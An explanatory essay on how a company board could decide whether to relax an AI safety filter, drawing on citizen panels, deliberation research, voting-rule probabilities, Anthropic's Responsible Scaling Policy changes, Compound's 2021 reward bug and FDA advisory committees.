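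Sullivan instead picked nine residents, none of whom did scientific research. They weren't a random sample, and several knew a good deal about health or safety, including the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse and a structural engineer.

The board had to advise on whether P3 research might harm public health, so it had to consider questions of fact as well as society's aims. Its members could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT, and obtain the laboratory plans. They received material from both sides before their first meeting, and spent more than 100 hours over about four months on hearings and discussion. Scientists for and against the research testified, and in a mock trial the two sides questioned each other while the board acted as the jury.

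In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the national guidelines, with extra conditions. According to The Harvard Crimson, the board took these conditions from the reports of other groups that had studied the research, so its members didn't have to invent laboratory precautions themselves. Harvard biologists Matthew Meselson and George Wald, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work.

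The council ended the pause in February and turned the recommendations into law. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge went beyond the national guidelines by requiring specific safety training for laboratory workers and a place for technicians' representatives on the committees that oversaw the research. A citizens' committee then took over the monitoring, with advice from three former board members, as Dahl reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977).

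The outbreaks critics feared didn't happen, and the national authorities relaxed their guidelines over the following years. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The research might have been just as safe without the board's conditions, so this outcome doesn't prove that the board judged the risk well. But the residents learned enough about a technical dispute to reach a decision that prominent scientists on both sides respected. However, few company directors would spend 100 hours on a single filter.

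### Small panels that inform other voters

Assemblies on AI have so far been shorter. In the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, forty residents met over eight days. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes it as the country's first national public assembly on AI governance. According to George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI*, the organisers chose the members at random, paid them and held the meetings online. The members heard from experts and discussed the use of AI in administration, health, internet search and face recognition, including who should be responsible for harm.

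The organisers showed that randomly chosen people will spend days on such questions without having to travel. But most of the questions depended on values, so nobody could mark the members' answers right or wrong, as researchers did in the debate experiments. The assembly also could not make anyone follow its advice.

For each Citizens' Initiative Review in Oregon, 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens spend three to five days on one ballot measure, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. They question expert witnesses, compare each side's claims and write a statement. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to registered voters before the election.

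*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined survey experiments on 13 such reviews held between 2010 and 2018. The experiments tested 10,872 registered voters on 82 factual claims, with about six claims per voter. Reading the panel's statement increased voters' knowledge, especially among those with more faith in this kind of deliberation. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* reports that one statement also changed how readers weighed competing values and how they intended to vote.

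Gastil (2014) argues in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* that voters who rely on endorsements would do better to follow a panel of people like themselves who have studied the measure. This could work well for AI safeguards, where endorsements are hard to interpret. But if somebody misleads the panel, thousands of voters may repeat its mistake.

### How discussion goes wrong

Groups tend to talk about what everybody knows. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom they had designed to be the best. When every student read all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. In other groups the researchers divided the candidate's good points among the four students, so that nobody saw all of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate, although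 the members of each group together had all the information.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 studies of this kind. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Chance alone can cause part of the problem. Suppose each director who knows a fact has a 20% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all nine know will come up 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹), while a fact only one knows will come up 20% of the time. If only one director has noticed that the engineer tested the filter just in English, the board will probably not discuss it.

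Lu and colleagues found that groups made better decisions when they shared more of the information that only some members had. The chair can encourage this by asking each director to write down anything the others might not know, then reading the whole list aloud before anyone gives an opinion.

Confident people can also have too much influence. In a 2009 study, Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff gave small groups of students mathematical problems. In 94% of cases, the group's final answer was the first one anyone suggested. Dominant members seemed more competent to the others, though they were no better at mathematics. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 45% of the answers people initially gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

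People's confidence seems to be a better guide to whether they are right once they have heard both sides. Khan and colleagues found that judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time, compared with 74% in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Further discussion made almost no difference to accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When Carro and colleagues instead combined the judges' separate answers by majority vote, groups were right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. Giving confident judges more weight raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%, but the weighted groups had also been about three points more accurate before it.

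The directors should therefore write down their votes, and how confident they are, after hearing both sides but before talking to each other. It may also help if they have different backgrounds. In panels of seven copies of one AI model, outnumbered members gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. People may behave differently, but nine directors with similar careers could well have the same weakness as the panels of identical models.

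Finally, hearing two sides can make people think that experts are evenly divided when they aren't. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some of them also read one comment from each side. Those who did saw less difference between the claims that most economists agreed on and the claims that divided them, even though everyone had seen the same numbers.

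So the chair's announcement that 19 of 20 reviewers consider the filter safe may not be enough. Letting the critic agree with the engineer, as Elasky and colleagues did, is better than ordering somebody to disagree. The two experts can then list what they agree on and debate only the rest. If the critic accepts the English results but worries about Portuguese, the directors should hear an argument about Portuguese.

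### A briefing for the nine directors

The invented board could combine these methods in a briefing that takes each director about five and a half hours. The timings are estimates based on judgement, and no experiment has tested this exact procedure.

The engineer argues for the change. The critic comes from outside the engineer's team, can test the filter directly and is paid the same whatever the conclusion. A record-keeper holds the original test reports and checks both experts' figures against them, much as software checked the passages in the story experiments. The chair runs the meetings without taking a side. Eight directors work in pairs, and each pair does one of the four checks on the engineer's account. The ninth director keeps a list of unanswered questions.

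| Stage | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test the old and new filters | Critic | 20 hours over two weeks |
| Write a two-page statement each, then a joint list of agreed and disputed claims | Engineer and critic, with the record-keeper | 4 hours each |
| Read the statements and original records, and make the checks | Directors | 2 hours |
| Write down a first vote, a confidence level and any fact the others may not know | Directors | 15 minutes |
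| Open the first meeting by reading out the facts and the results of the checks | Chair and directors | 30 minutes |
| Present the disputed claims and reply to each other | Engineer and critic | 45 minutes |
| Ask questions, putting each one to both experts | Directors | 1 hour |
| Collect missing documents and run small extra tests | Record-keeper and critic | At least two days |
| Hold a second meeting on the new evidence, with a last reply from each side | Everyone | 45 minutes |
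| Write down a final vote, a confidence level and the main reason | Directors | 15 minutes |

Because the order of the arguments may matter, five directors should read the engineer's statement first, and the other four should read the critic's first. The critic should speak first at one meeting and the engineer at the other. Before the final vote, any director who has just changed her mind should hear one more reply from the side she no longer supports, and then both experts leave.

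The two days between the meetings are the part a busy board is most likely to cut, but they give the directors their only chance to see evidence that neither expert chose to bring. If the extra tests need more than two days, the chair should postpone the second meeting.

If the critic finds nothing wrong with the new filter, the chair should cancel the debate and tell the directors why. The directors can then use the question hour to ask what the critic tested and in which languages.

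## Choosing the voting rule

After the briefing, the nine directors still need a voting rule that sets how many yes votes a change needs, how to count people who don't vote, and whether anyone can block the result. Requiring more yes votes stops more harmful changes but also blocks more sound ones. The directors should settle the rule before they know how this vote will go, or they may choose whichever rule produces the result they want.

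### How many votes to require

Suppose the directors vote independently and each has a reliability of 0.6. If a change is harmful, each votes yes with probability 0.4, and at least five of them do so about 27% of the time. The probability that at least seven do is

36 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6² + 9 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6 + 0.4⁹ = 2.1% + 0.4% + 0.03% ≈ 2.5%,

because there are 36 ways to pick seven directors out of nine and 9 ways to pick eight. For a sound change, 0.4 and 0.6 swap places.

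| Yes votes needed | Harmful change passes | Sound change passes | Best rule if passing a harmful change is this many times as bad as blocking a sound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 73% | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| 6 | 9.9% | 48% | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| 7 | 2.5% | 23% | 3.4 to 7.6 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 7.1% | 7.6 to 17 |
| 9 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 17 to 38 |

The last column assumes that sound and harmful proposals are equally common. A change that gets a vote of exactly seven to two is therefore 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely to be sound as harmful. The board should act on such a vote unless it thinks passing a harmful change is more than 7.6 times as bad as blocking a sound one. If two thirds of proposals are sound, every figure in the column doubles.

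A board that considers approving a harmful change 50 times as bad as rejecting a sound one shouldn't approve a change even if all nine directors vote for it, because a unanimous vote makes the odds only 38 to 1 that the change is sound. The board needs better evidence, which no voting rule can provide.

### What happens when directors copy the engineer

These figures change a great deal if the directors aren't independent. Take the earlier case in which each copies the engineer half the time, and the engineer is also right 60% of the time. If the change is harmful and needs seven votes:

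1. The engineer wrongly recommends it 40% of the time. A director then votes yes if she copies (0.5) or if she judges alone and gets it wrong (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so her probability of voting yes is 0.7. At least seven directors vote yes 46.3% of the time.
2. The engineer rightly opposes it 60% of the time. A director then votes yes only if she judges alone and gets it wrong, which has a probability of 0.2. At least seven do so 0.03% of the time.
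3. The harmful change passes 0.4 × 46.3% + 0.6 × 0.03% = 18.5% of the time.

That is more than seven times the 2.5% for independent directors. A sound change passes 44% of the time. Independent directors who required only six votes would pass fewer harmful changes (9.9%) and more sound ones (48%). If all nine directors always copied the engineer, a harmful change would pass 40% of the time under any rule in the table, including unanimity.

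A supermajority therefore doesn't replace independent judgement, but it blocks far fewer sound changes when directors judge better. If the briefing raised each director's reliability to 0.8 and they voted independently, a seven-vote rule would pass 74% of sound changes and only 0.03% of harmful ones.

### A higher bar for loosening than for tightening

If the board wrongly loosens the filter, somebody may die, whereas wrongly tightening it deprives students of some homework help until somebody corrects the mistake. This difference in harm is a good reason to require, say, seven votes to loosen the filter and five to tighten it. The reason is weaker when tightening can also do irreversible harm, for example by blocking advice on how to treat a poisoning.

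The main objection is that requiring more votes to loosen safeguards than to tighten them keeps bad safeguards in place. If directors vote independently and each judges correctly 60% of the time, a harmful tightening passes 27% of the time. Undoing it counts as loosening, so it needs seven votes and passes only 23% of the time. Over many votes, the filter will tend to get stricter, whether or not it should. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, makes a similar complaint about safety policies in general in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but not hard to change every policy.

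One remedy is to let any tightening that passes with fewer than seven votes expire after a year unless five directors renew it. If the directors learned nothing during the year and judged afresh, only 9% of harmful tightenings would pass and still be in force after it, but only 60% of sound ones would too. A year of complaints and test results should help them do better.

If loosening a safeguard takes more votes than tightening one, somebody also has to decide which a proposal does, and many do both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. The same update lets the company show the complete report to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance had to receive it. A proposer could describe this package as tightening or loosening. The chair should split such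 packages and apply the higher threshold to whatever loosens a safeguard. If the parts can't be separated, the whole package should have to meet the higher threshold.

A proposer may also resubmit a rejected change. If the directors formed fresh opinions each time, a harmful change that needed seven votes would have a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. In practice the risk is smaller, because most directors would repeat their earlier votes. The chair should still ask for new evidence before allowing another vote.

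### Quorum and abstention

"Two thirds" can mean two thirds of all members, of those present, or of the votes cast. Suppose six of the nine directors attend and three of them abstain. Two thirds of the members is six votes, and two thirds of those present is four. Two thirds of the votes cast is only two, so two directors could relax the filter for everybody.

A quorum, a minimum number of participants, prevents the most extreme cases. But with a quorum of five and a simple majority, three directors can still decide. Opponents can also use a quorum to win by staying away. If the quorum is eight, a proposal that would pass by six votes to three fails when two of its opponents leave. Italian referendums on repealing a law have this weakness because they count only if more than half of eligible voters take part. In 2005, opponents of relaxing the country's law on fertility treatment urged people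 not to vote. Only about a quarter of eligible voters took part, so the law stayed, although most of those who voted wanted to change it.

Requiring a fixed number of yes votes avoids this problem, since staying away then has the same effect as voting no. Abstaining also has that effect, though, so a director who knows she is badly informed can't leave the decision to better-informed colleagues. A compromise is to require two thirds of the votes cast and at least five yes votes. If three directors abstain, the change then passes by five votes to one but fails by four to two.

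A quorum gives less protection in a token vote, where an attacker's borrowed tokens may count towards it.

### Secret and simultaneous ballots

A secret ballot hides how each person voted. A simultaneous ballot stops people from seeing other votes before they cast their own, which prevents the cascades that can start when directors vote in turn. Secrecy matters most when a voter has something to fear, such as a chief executive who wants the change and can influence whether a director keeps her seat. But secrecy also keeps students and possible victims from learning who approved the filter.

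For most boards, a simultaneous vote that later becomes public is probably best. Each director writes down a vote and a reason, the chair opens them all together, and the minutes record the names. If directors have good reason to fear retaliation, the chair should keep the names secret and publish only the count and the reasons.

Token votes often show a running total while voting is open, so late voters can follow early ones. Software can prevent this by requiring each voter to publish a scrambled code, calculated from their vote and a secret number. After voting closes, voters reveal both, and anyone can check that they match the code. But the votes are then public, so someone who bribed voters can check that they voted as asked.

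### Giving somebody a veto

A veto lets one person or body block a change no matter how many others support it. Its value depends on whether the holder knows something the voters don't.

If five votes are enough to pass a change, the directors who copy the engineer half the time approve 37% of harmful changes and 63% of sound ones. Adding a reviewer who judges independently, is right 90% of the time, and vetoes whatever she thinks is harmful reduces these rates to 3.7% and 57%. Requiring seven votes instead of adding the reviewer would let through more harmful changes (18.5%) and fewer sound ones (44%) than the reviewer does.

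A reviewer who was right only 60% of the time would let through 15% of harmful changes and 38% of sound ones, so the board should look at her record before giving her the power to block changes. Her access to the system limits what she can establish. The board could also require her to give written reasons by a deadline, so that she can't block a change by never replying.

### Why unanimity can make things worse

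Requiring unanimity gives every voter a veto, so if nine directors each voted honestly on their own judgement, a harmful change would almost never pass. But in 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that sensible voters may not vote this way, and that a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that decides by majority.

Suppose a director thinks the relaxed filter is dangerous. Under a unanimity rule, her vote matters only if the other eight directors all vote yes, since otherwise the change fails anyway. But if all eight think the filter is safe, she is probably mistaken, so she votes yes. Her colleagues can reason the same way. Several of their yes votes may then come from directors who also have doubts, so the eight votes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

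Suppose the directors think that passing a harmful change is twice as bad as blocking a sound one, and that harmful and sound changes are equally common. If each director chooses the best way to vote given how the others vote, a director with doubts will vote yes about half the time. The board then passes 3.7% of harmful changes, compared with 0.03% if everyone voted honestly. If 101 voters reason this way under a unanimity rule, they pass 3.7% of harmful changes and 11% of sound ones. Under simple majority, 101 honest, independent voters would pass about 2% of harmful changes and 98% of sound ones.

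People seem to vote this way to some extent. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that many participants voted to convict against their own evidence when a conviction had to be unanimous, though the groups' decisions did not match the theory well. Peter Coughlan argued the same year that unanimity can work much better if jurors share what they know before voting. So if a board insists on unanimity, its members should write down their doubts and read them out before the final vote.

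### Delegating votes to people who know more

Some organisations let members give their vote to somebody they trust. This is called liquid democracy when each voter can choose again for every decision. Token holders often delegate because few have time to read every proposal. Delegating seems better than guessing, but it loses whatever the person delegating knows.

Suppose one of the nine directors is a chemist who is right 70% of the time, while the other eight are right 60% of the time, and all judge independently.

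| Directors who give the chemist their vote | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.7% |
| 1 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 74.1% |
| 8 | 70.0% |

Delegating one vote helps very slightly, but delegating a second does harm. The chemist must be right more than about 77% of the time for giving her every vote to be better than having everyone vote.

Joseph Campbell, Alessandra Casella and colleagues reported two experiments on delegation in 2022. In the laboratory, they told participants exactly how reliable the information was. Online, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, without knowing precisely how good they or the experts were at this. In both experiments, groups that could delegate made worse decisions than either groups in which everyone voted or groups whose members could abstain. In the laboratory, this happened because people delegated too much. The online participants also delegated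 very often.

Abstaining may be safer than delegating because it strengthens everyone who still votes instead of adding weight to one person's mistakes. An organisation that allows delegation could limit each delegate to one extra vote and let people take their votes back at any time. Company law often prevents directors from delegating their votes to a colleague, but a director who copies the engineer's vote has in effect delegated her own, and the count won't show it.

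### How Anthropic changed its own policy

Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, reportedly unanimously. It loosened some safeguards and added others, so it would have been hard to classify under a rule that sets one voting threshold for loosening safeguards and another for adding them.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that this promise was never absolute. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

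Version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause. Protecting the model from theft by state-backed hackers had been a commitment and became a recommendation for the whole industry. The existing protections against chemical and biological misuse stayed. The company added a public risk report every three to six months, which can cover models it uses only internally, and promised outside review of some reports. It also added a "roadmap" of safety goals that it would grade itself on but need not meet.

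Karnofsky considers the reports and the roadmap at least partly incompatible with the old policy, so the directors might not have been able to accept these additions while rejecting the rest.

#### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the capability levels that triggered stronger safeguards had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

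Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed certain lines could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. People can become less honest about a finding when a rule attaches a severe consequence to it, so a board that requires more votes for "high risk" changes should expect proposers to describe their changes as low risk.

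In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he thinks admitting the change was better than breaking the old commitments quietly. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable, so his complaint is mainly that Anthropic should never have made the promise.

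Mowshowitz also reports that the board approved the changes only "very recently" before their release. An Anthropic employee he quotes says staff could see early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025 and had access to near-final drafts for at least three months. Boards normally vote on a finished document, so the timing alone isn't suspicious. But directors who receive one polished proposal after a year of work may find it hard to ask for a different one.

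Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. Still, they would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make commitments it wouldn't follow, and they value the new reports. In their view, whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors respond. They also suggest requiring board approval to release any model above a set level of capability.

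#### Who must approve what

Anthropic has updated its Responsible Scaling Policy four times since February. On 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current. Under that version, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, shares most decisions with the chief executive.

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Changing the policy | The chief executive and the officer propose, and the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
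| Approving an ordinary risk report and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the officer, who then inform the board and the trust |
| Approving a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks other developers already pose | The board and the trust must both approve |
| Choosing outside reviewers | The company, after consulting the board and with the trust's approval |
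| Requesting an outside review | The trust can request one of any risk report |

The trust can therefore veto some risk reports and the choice of reviewers, but not changes to the policy itself. The powers it gained in version 3.2 are written into that policy, so the board could remove them after only consulting the trust. Anthropic applies the same rule to every policy change, whether it loosens or tightens a safeguard.

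The officer makes judgement calls about how the policy applies, presumably including whether a case relies heavily enough on other developers' risks to need approval from the board and the trust. If it doesn't, the officer and the chief executive can approve the report themselves. Timing can also weaken a vote. Outside reviewers receive a report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the directors may vote before seeing the review. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the vote, and may later require this.

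Anthropic can still pause without a rule that forces it to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he still opposes a halt to AI development but wants to slow it down. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at serious cost. The pause is too recent to show whether it meets that condition, and a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to end the pause.

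#### What a unanimous vote shows

On the invented board, a nine-to-nothing vote for a change makes the odds 38 to 1 that it is sound if the directors judged independently. The same vote makes the odds only 5 to 1 if each copied the engineer half the time, and 1.5 to 1 if all of them always copied.

The same applies to Anthropic's vote. The directors may have voted unanimously because each of them studied the policy and agreed with it, or because they all trusted the same executives. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the directors read, whether anyone argued against the change, and what each of them thought before the discussion. They may also have agreed because they all wanted the company to keep up with its competitors, in which case the vote would reflect a shared aim rather than evidence about risk.

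Who chooses the directors also matters. According to an early description of the trust, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees with no financial interest in the company would elect most of the board within four years. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and began presenting the offer to investors on 10 November, according to its *Announcements*.

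Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives shareholders no vote on safeguard changes, so they could affect such changes only indirectly, for example through any say they have in choosing directors. Anyone judging a later safeguard vote should therefore check who chose the directors who took part, and whether the trust had elected most of them.

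## Having experts review the change

Someone who can test the filter can give the directors information that they can't get from any voting rule. But a review protects them only if the reviewers would notice a serious fault and report it. A review doesn't guarantee either, as users of a blockchain lending system discovered in 2021.

### Compound's Proposal 62

Compound lets people deposit cryptocurrency for others to borrow. It rewards both groups with COMP, a token whose holders vote on changes to the system. Until September 2021, Compound paid depositors and borrowers at the same rate in each market, so some people earned more in rewards for borrowing than they paid in interest. In *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, Tyler Loewen asked token holders to approve new code that set a separate rate for each group and fixed three earlier bugs.

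Loewen wrote the full implementation. Other contributors supplied an early version, rewrote tests or helped find the three bugs, and Compound Labs, the company behind the system, reviewed the work. The code had run for nearly a month on a test network, where tokens have no real value, and Loewen told voters that everything was working as expected. Token holders approved the proposal by 729,781 votes to 0, and it took effect on 29 September, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021).

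The new code went wrong when it calculated certain users' rewards:

1. Each market has a counter that rises as the market earns rewards. The code pays users according to how far the counter has risen since their last payment.
2. The proposal set the counters of some markets to a fixed starting value. Some long-standing users of those markets had no earlier reading on record, so the code treated their reading as zero.
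3. The code should have replaced that zero with the starting value if the market's counter had reached it. Instead, it did so only if the counter had gone past it.
4. In markets that paid no rewards, the counter stood exactly at the starting value. The code therefore kept the zero and credited these users as if the counter had climbed all the way from nothing.

Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency losses, explained that the whole error was using "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" in two places.

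On the first day, The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that $80 million was at risk. But tokens kept flowing into the contract that paid the rewards, and any repair needed another vote. The Tally Newsletter later estimated that about 480,000 tokens, worth up to $140 million, had been at risk. Users' deposits were safe. By mid-October, people had returned about 163,000 tokens, another 130,000 had never left the contract, and roughly 200,000 were still missing.

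Afterwards, Compound's users discussed reviewing large code changes more rigorously, running more tests and simulations before each vote, and adding a way to reverse a faulty proposal. A simulation, which runs the new code on a copy of the real accounts, would probably have exposed the error. A test with newly created accounts could easily miss it, because the error affected only long-standing users of certain markets.

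The token holders had good evidence that a review had happened, but almost none that it was thorough. They could see who had worked on the proposal, but not which faults each person had looked for. Most of the people credited had also helped to write or repair the code, so few of them were new to it.

A board can measure how thorough a review is by hiding known faults in a copy of the filter. If the reviewers find only six out of ten, they have probably missed some real faults too. If two reviewers work separately, the board can also estimate how many faults remain by comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults on the first reviewer's list, so she probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests that there are about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The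 number remaining is probably higher, because both reviewers will tend to miss the faults that are hardest to see.

### Who picks the reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long used expert review. Before deciding whether to approve some drugs, it asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. The committees also include patient and consumer representatives.

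*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), an analysis of votes by 1,379 members, shows why members' financial ties matter. The odds of voting in favour of a drug's maker were 1.49 times as high for members with financial ties only to that company as for members without ties, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on advisory boards only for that company. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting for the company, these ratios would imply chances of 69% and 88% for the other two groups.

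FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Financial ties may not have changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire advisers who already like their products. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence that members' interests affected their votes. The pattern was clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony compared with speakers without them.

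Some ties are hard to spot. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review, and the representatives often didn't disclose the connection at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed any votes.

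On the invented board, neither the engineer nor the engineer's manager should choose who reviews the filter. The directors could ask two outside bodies to nominate six qualified people, then draw three by lot and pay them a fixed fee. The reviewers should declare any work for the company or its competitors, and any role in an organisation that the company or a competitor funds. For example, if a chemistry teachers' association nominates someone, the directors should ask who funds it.

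### What question they answer

"Is the new filter safe?" is a poor question for a reviewer. Someone who answers yes has estimated how often the filter will fail and also decided how much failure is acceptable. Critics of expert review object that specialists present such value choices as facts. The board can largely prevent this by asking for estimates instead of a verdict:

- Out of 1,000 dangerous questions in each of our users' ten main languages, how many would the new filter miss?
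- How many extra dangerous answers a month would the change cause, and how uncertain is that estimate?
- What further test would be most likely to change the estimate?

The directors can then apply their own figure for how many refused students are as bad as one dangerous answer. If the directors also want a recommendation, the reviewers should state the figure they assumed. For example, the reviewers might write that the full relaxation is worthwhile for anyone whose figure is below 2,500, even on the most pessimistic estimate. The board should also define "dangerous" before the review, since a reviewer who counts only complete recipes will report far fewer failures than one who counts every useful hint.

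Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the wording of the FDA's questions to its advisory committees varied substantially even when the underlying decision was the same. For some drugs, the agency asked whether it should delay approval until a trial had finished. A member who thinks a drug probably works could vote for the delay, but vote for approval if asked about that instead. Daval and colleagues did not measure how much the wording affected votes, but a board can avoid the problem by showing reviewers the question early and letting them object to it.

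### What they may inspect

A reviewer who receives only the engineer's slides can check little more than whether they make sense. Each further kind of access lets the reviewers find different faults:

| What reviewers can examine | What they could find |
|---|---|
| The original test report | Missing tests, such as any language but English |
| The old and new filters, with freedom to try any question | Dangerous questions that only the new filter lets through |
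| The score the filter gives each question | Dangerous questions that it only just blocks |
| Real users' questions, with names removed | Ways in which people write that the engineer's tests left out |
| The company's other safeguards | Whether anything else would catch what the filter misses |

Reviewers' freedom to choose the test questions matters more than the number of tests. Suppose the relaxed filter misses 5% of dangerous questions in Portuguese. A reviewer who tries 100 such questions has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one failure. An engineer could run 10,000 tests in English without finding any of the Portuguese failures.

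The company may have good reasons to limit the reviewers' access. Users' conversations are private, and a list of questions that get past a chemical filter is dangerous in itself. The reviewers can work on the company's own secure computers and agree not to publish particular questions, but they should tell the board about anything they asked to see and didn't get. The record-keeper should confirm that the version the reviewers tested is the one the company will release.

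### Whether they advise or can block

FDA committees only advise, but the agency usually does what they recommend. Daval and colleagues studied 409 meetings held between 2010 and 2021 and found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes they could compare. By November 2022, the agency had approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also a third of those they opposed.

Many of those approvals came years after the vote, when new evidence may have been available. Within one year, the agency had followed 85% of votes for new drugs and 88% of votes against them. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019), which covers 2008 to 2015, describes the FDA as more cautious than its committees where the two disagreed. The time allowed for a decision may also explain that finding.

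The 88% doesn't show how much influence the committees had. The members may have persuaded the agency, or predicted what it was already going to do. Daval and colleagues point out that the agency may also have organised some committees to favour the decision it wanted. The agency is also free to decide against a committee's vote. It approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against, and approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the trial results its advisers had voted to wait for.

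An organisation can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The number of FDA committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. A board should therefore decide in advance which changes trigger a review, or give someone else the right to demand one. Anthropic's trust, for example, can demand a review of the company's risk reports.

The three reviewers could have a veto on narrow grounds that the board sets before they start, such as the filter missing more than 1 in 200 dangerous questions in any language tested. On everything else they would advise, and the directors would have to explain in writing if they went ahead anyway. Without such a rule, a company can easily discount its reviewers' doubts, as OpenAI did with some expert testers before a model update in 2025. A broader veto would let the reviewers decide how cautious the company should be, and that choice belongs to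 the voters.

### Whether to publish dissent

If three reviewers judge independently and are each right 80% of the time, a change they all approve is 64 times as likely to be sound as harmful, assuming that sound and harmful changes are equally common. If two approve and one objects, the change is only four times as likely to be sound as harmful. A report that the reviewers "recommended approval" would be accurate in both cases, so the directors need to see each reviewer's verdict and reasons.

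Whether reviewers disagree openly depends partly on how they vote. Until 2007, FDA committee members voted and explained themselves one after another. The agency then had them vote simultaneously, because it worried that later voters were following earlier ones. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016 and reports that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% before the change to 26% after it.

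Members may have stopped copying each other, but their discussions before the vote also changed. They covered a wider range of topics, shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to each other. When the researchers accounted for the wider discussions, the effect of the voting method shrank by more than half and could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that members who won't hear their colleagues' reasons during the vote have more incentive to ask for them beforehand.

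The decisions seem to have improved as well. Fewer of the drugs that committees recommended under the new method later left the market over safety or effectiveness, or needed the FDA's strongest warning. But a 2007 law also changed the rules on conflicts of interest, and Gentilini and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that such conflicts became less common afterwards. The voting method may therefore not explain all of the improvement.

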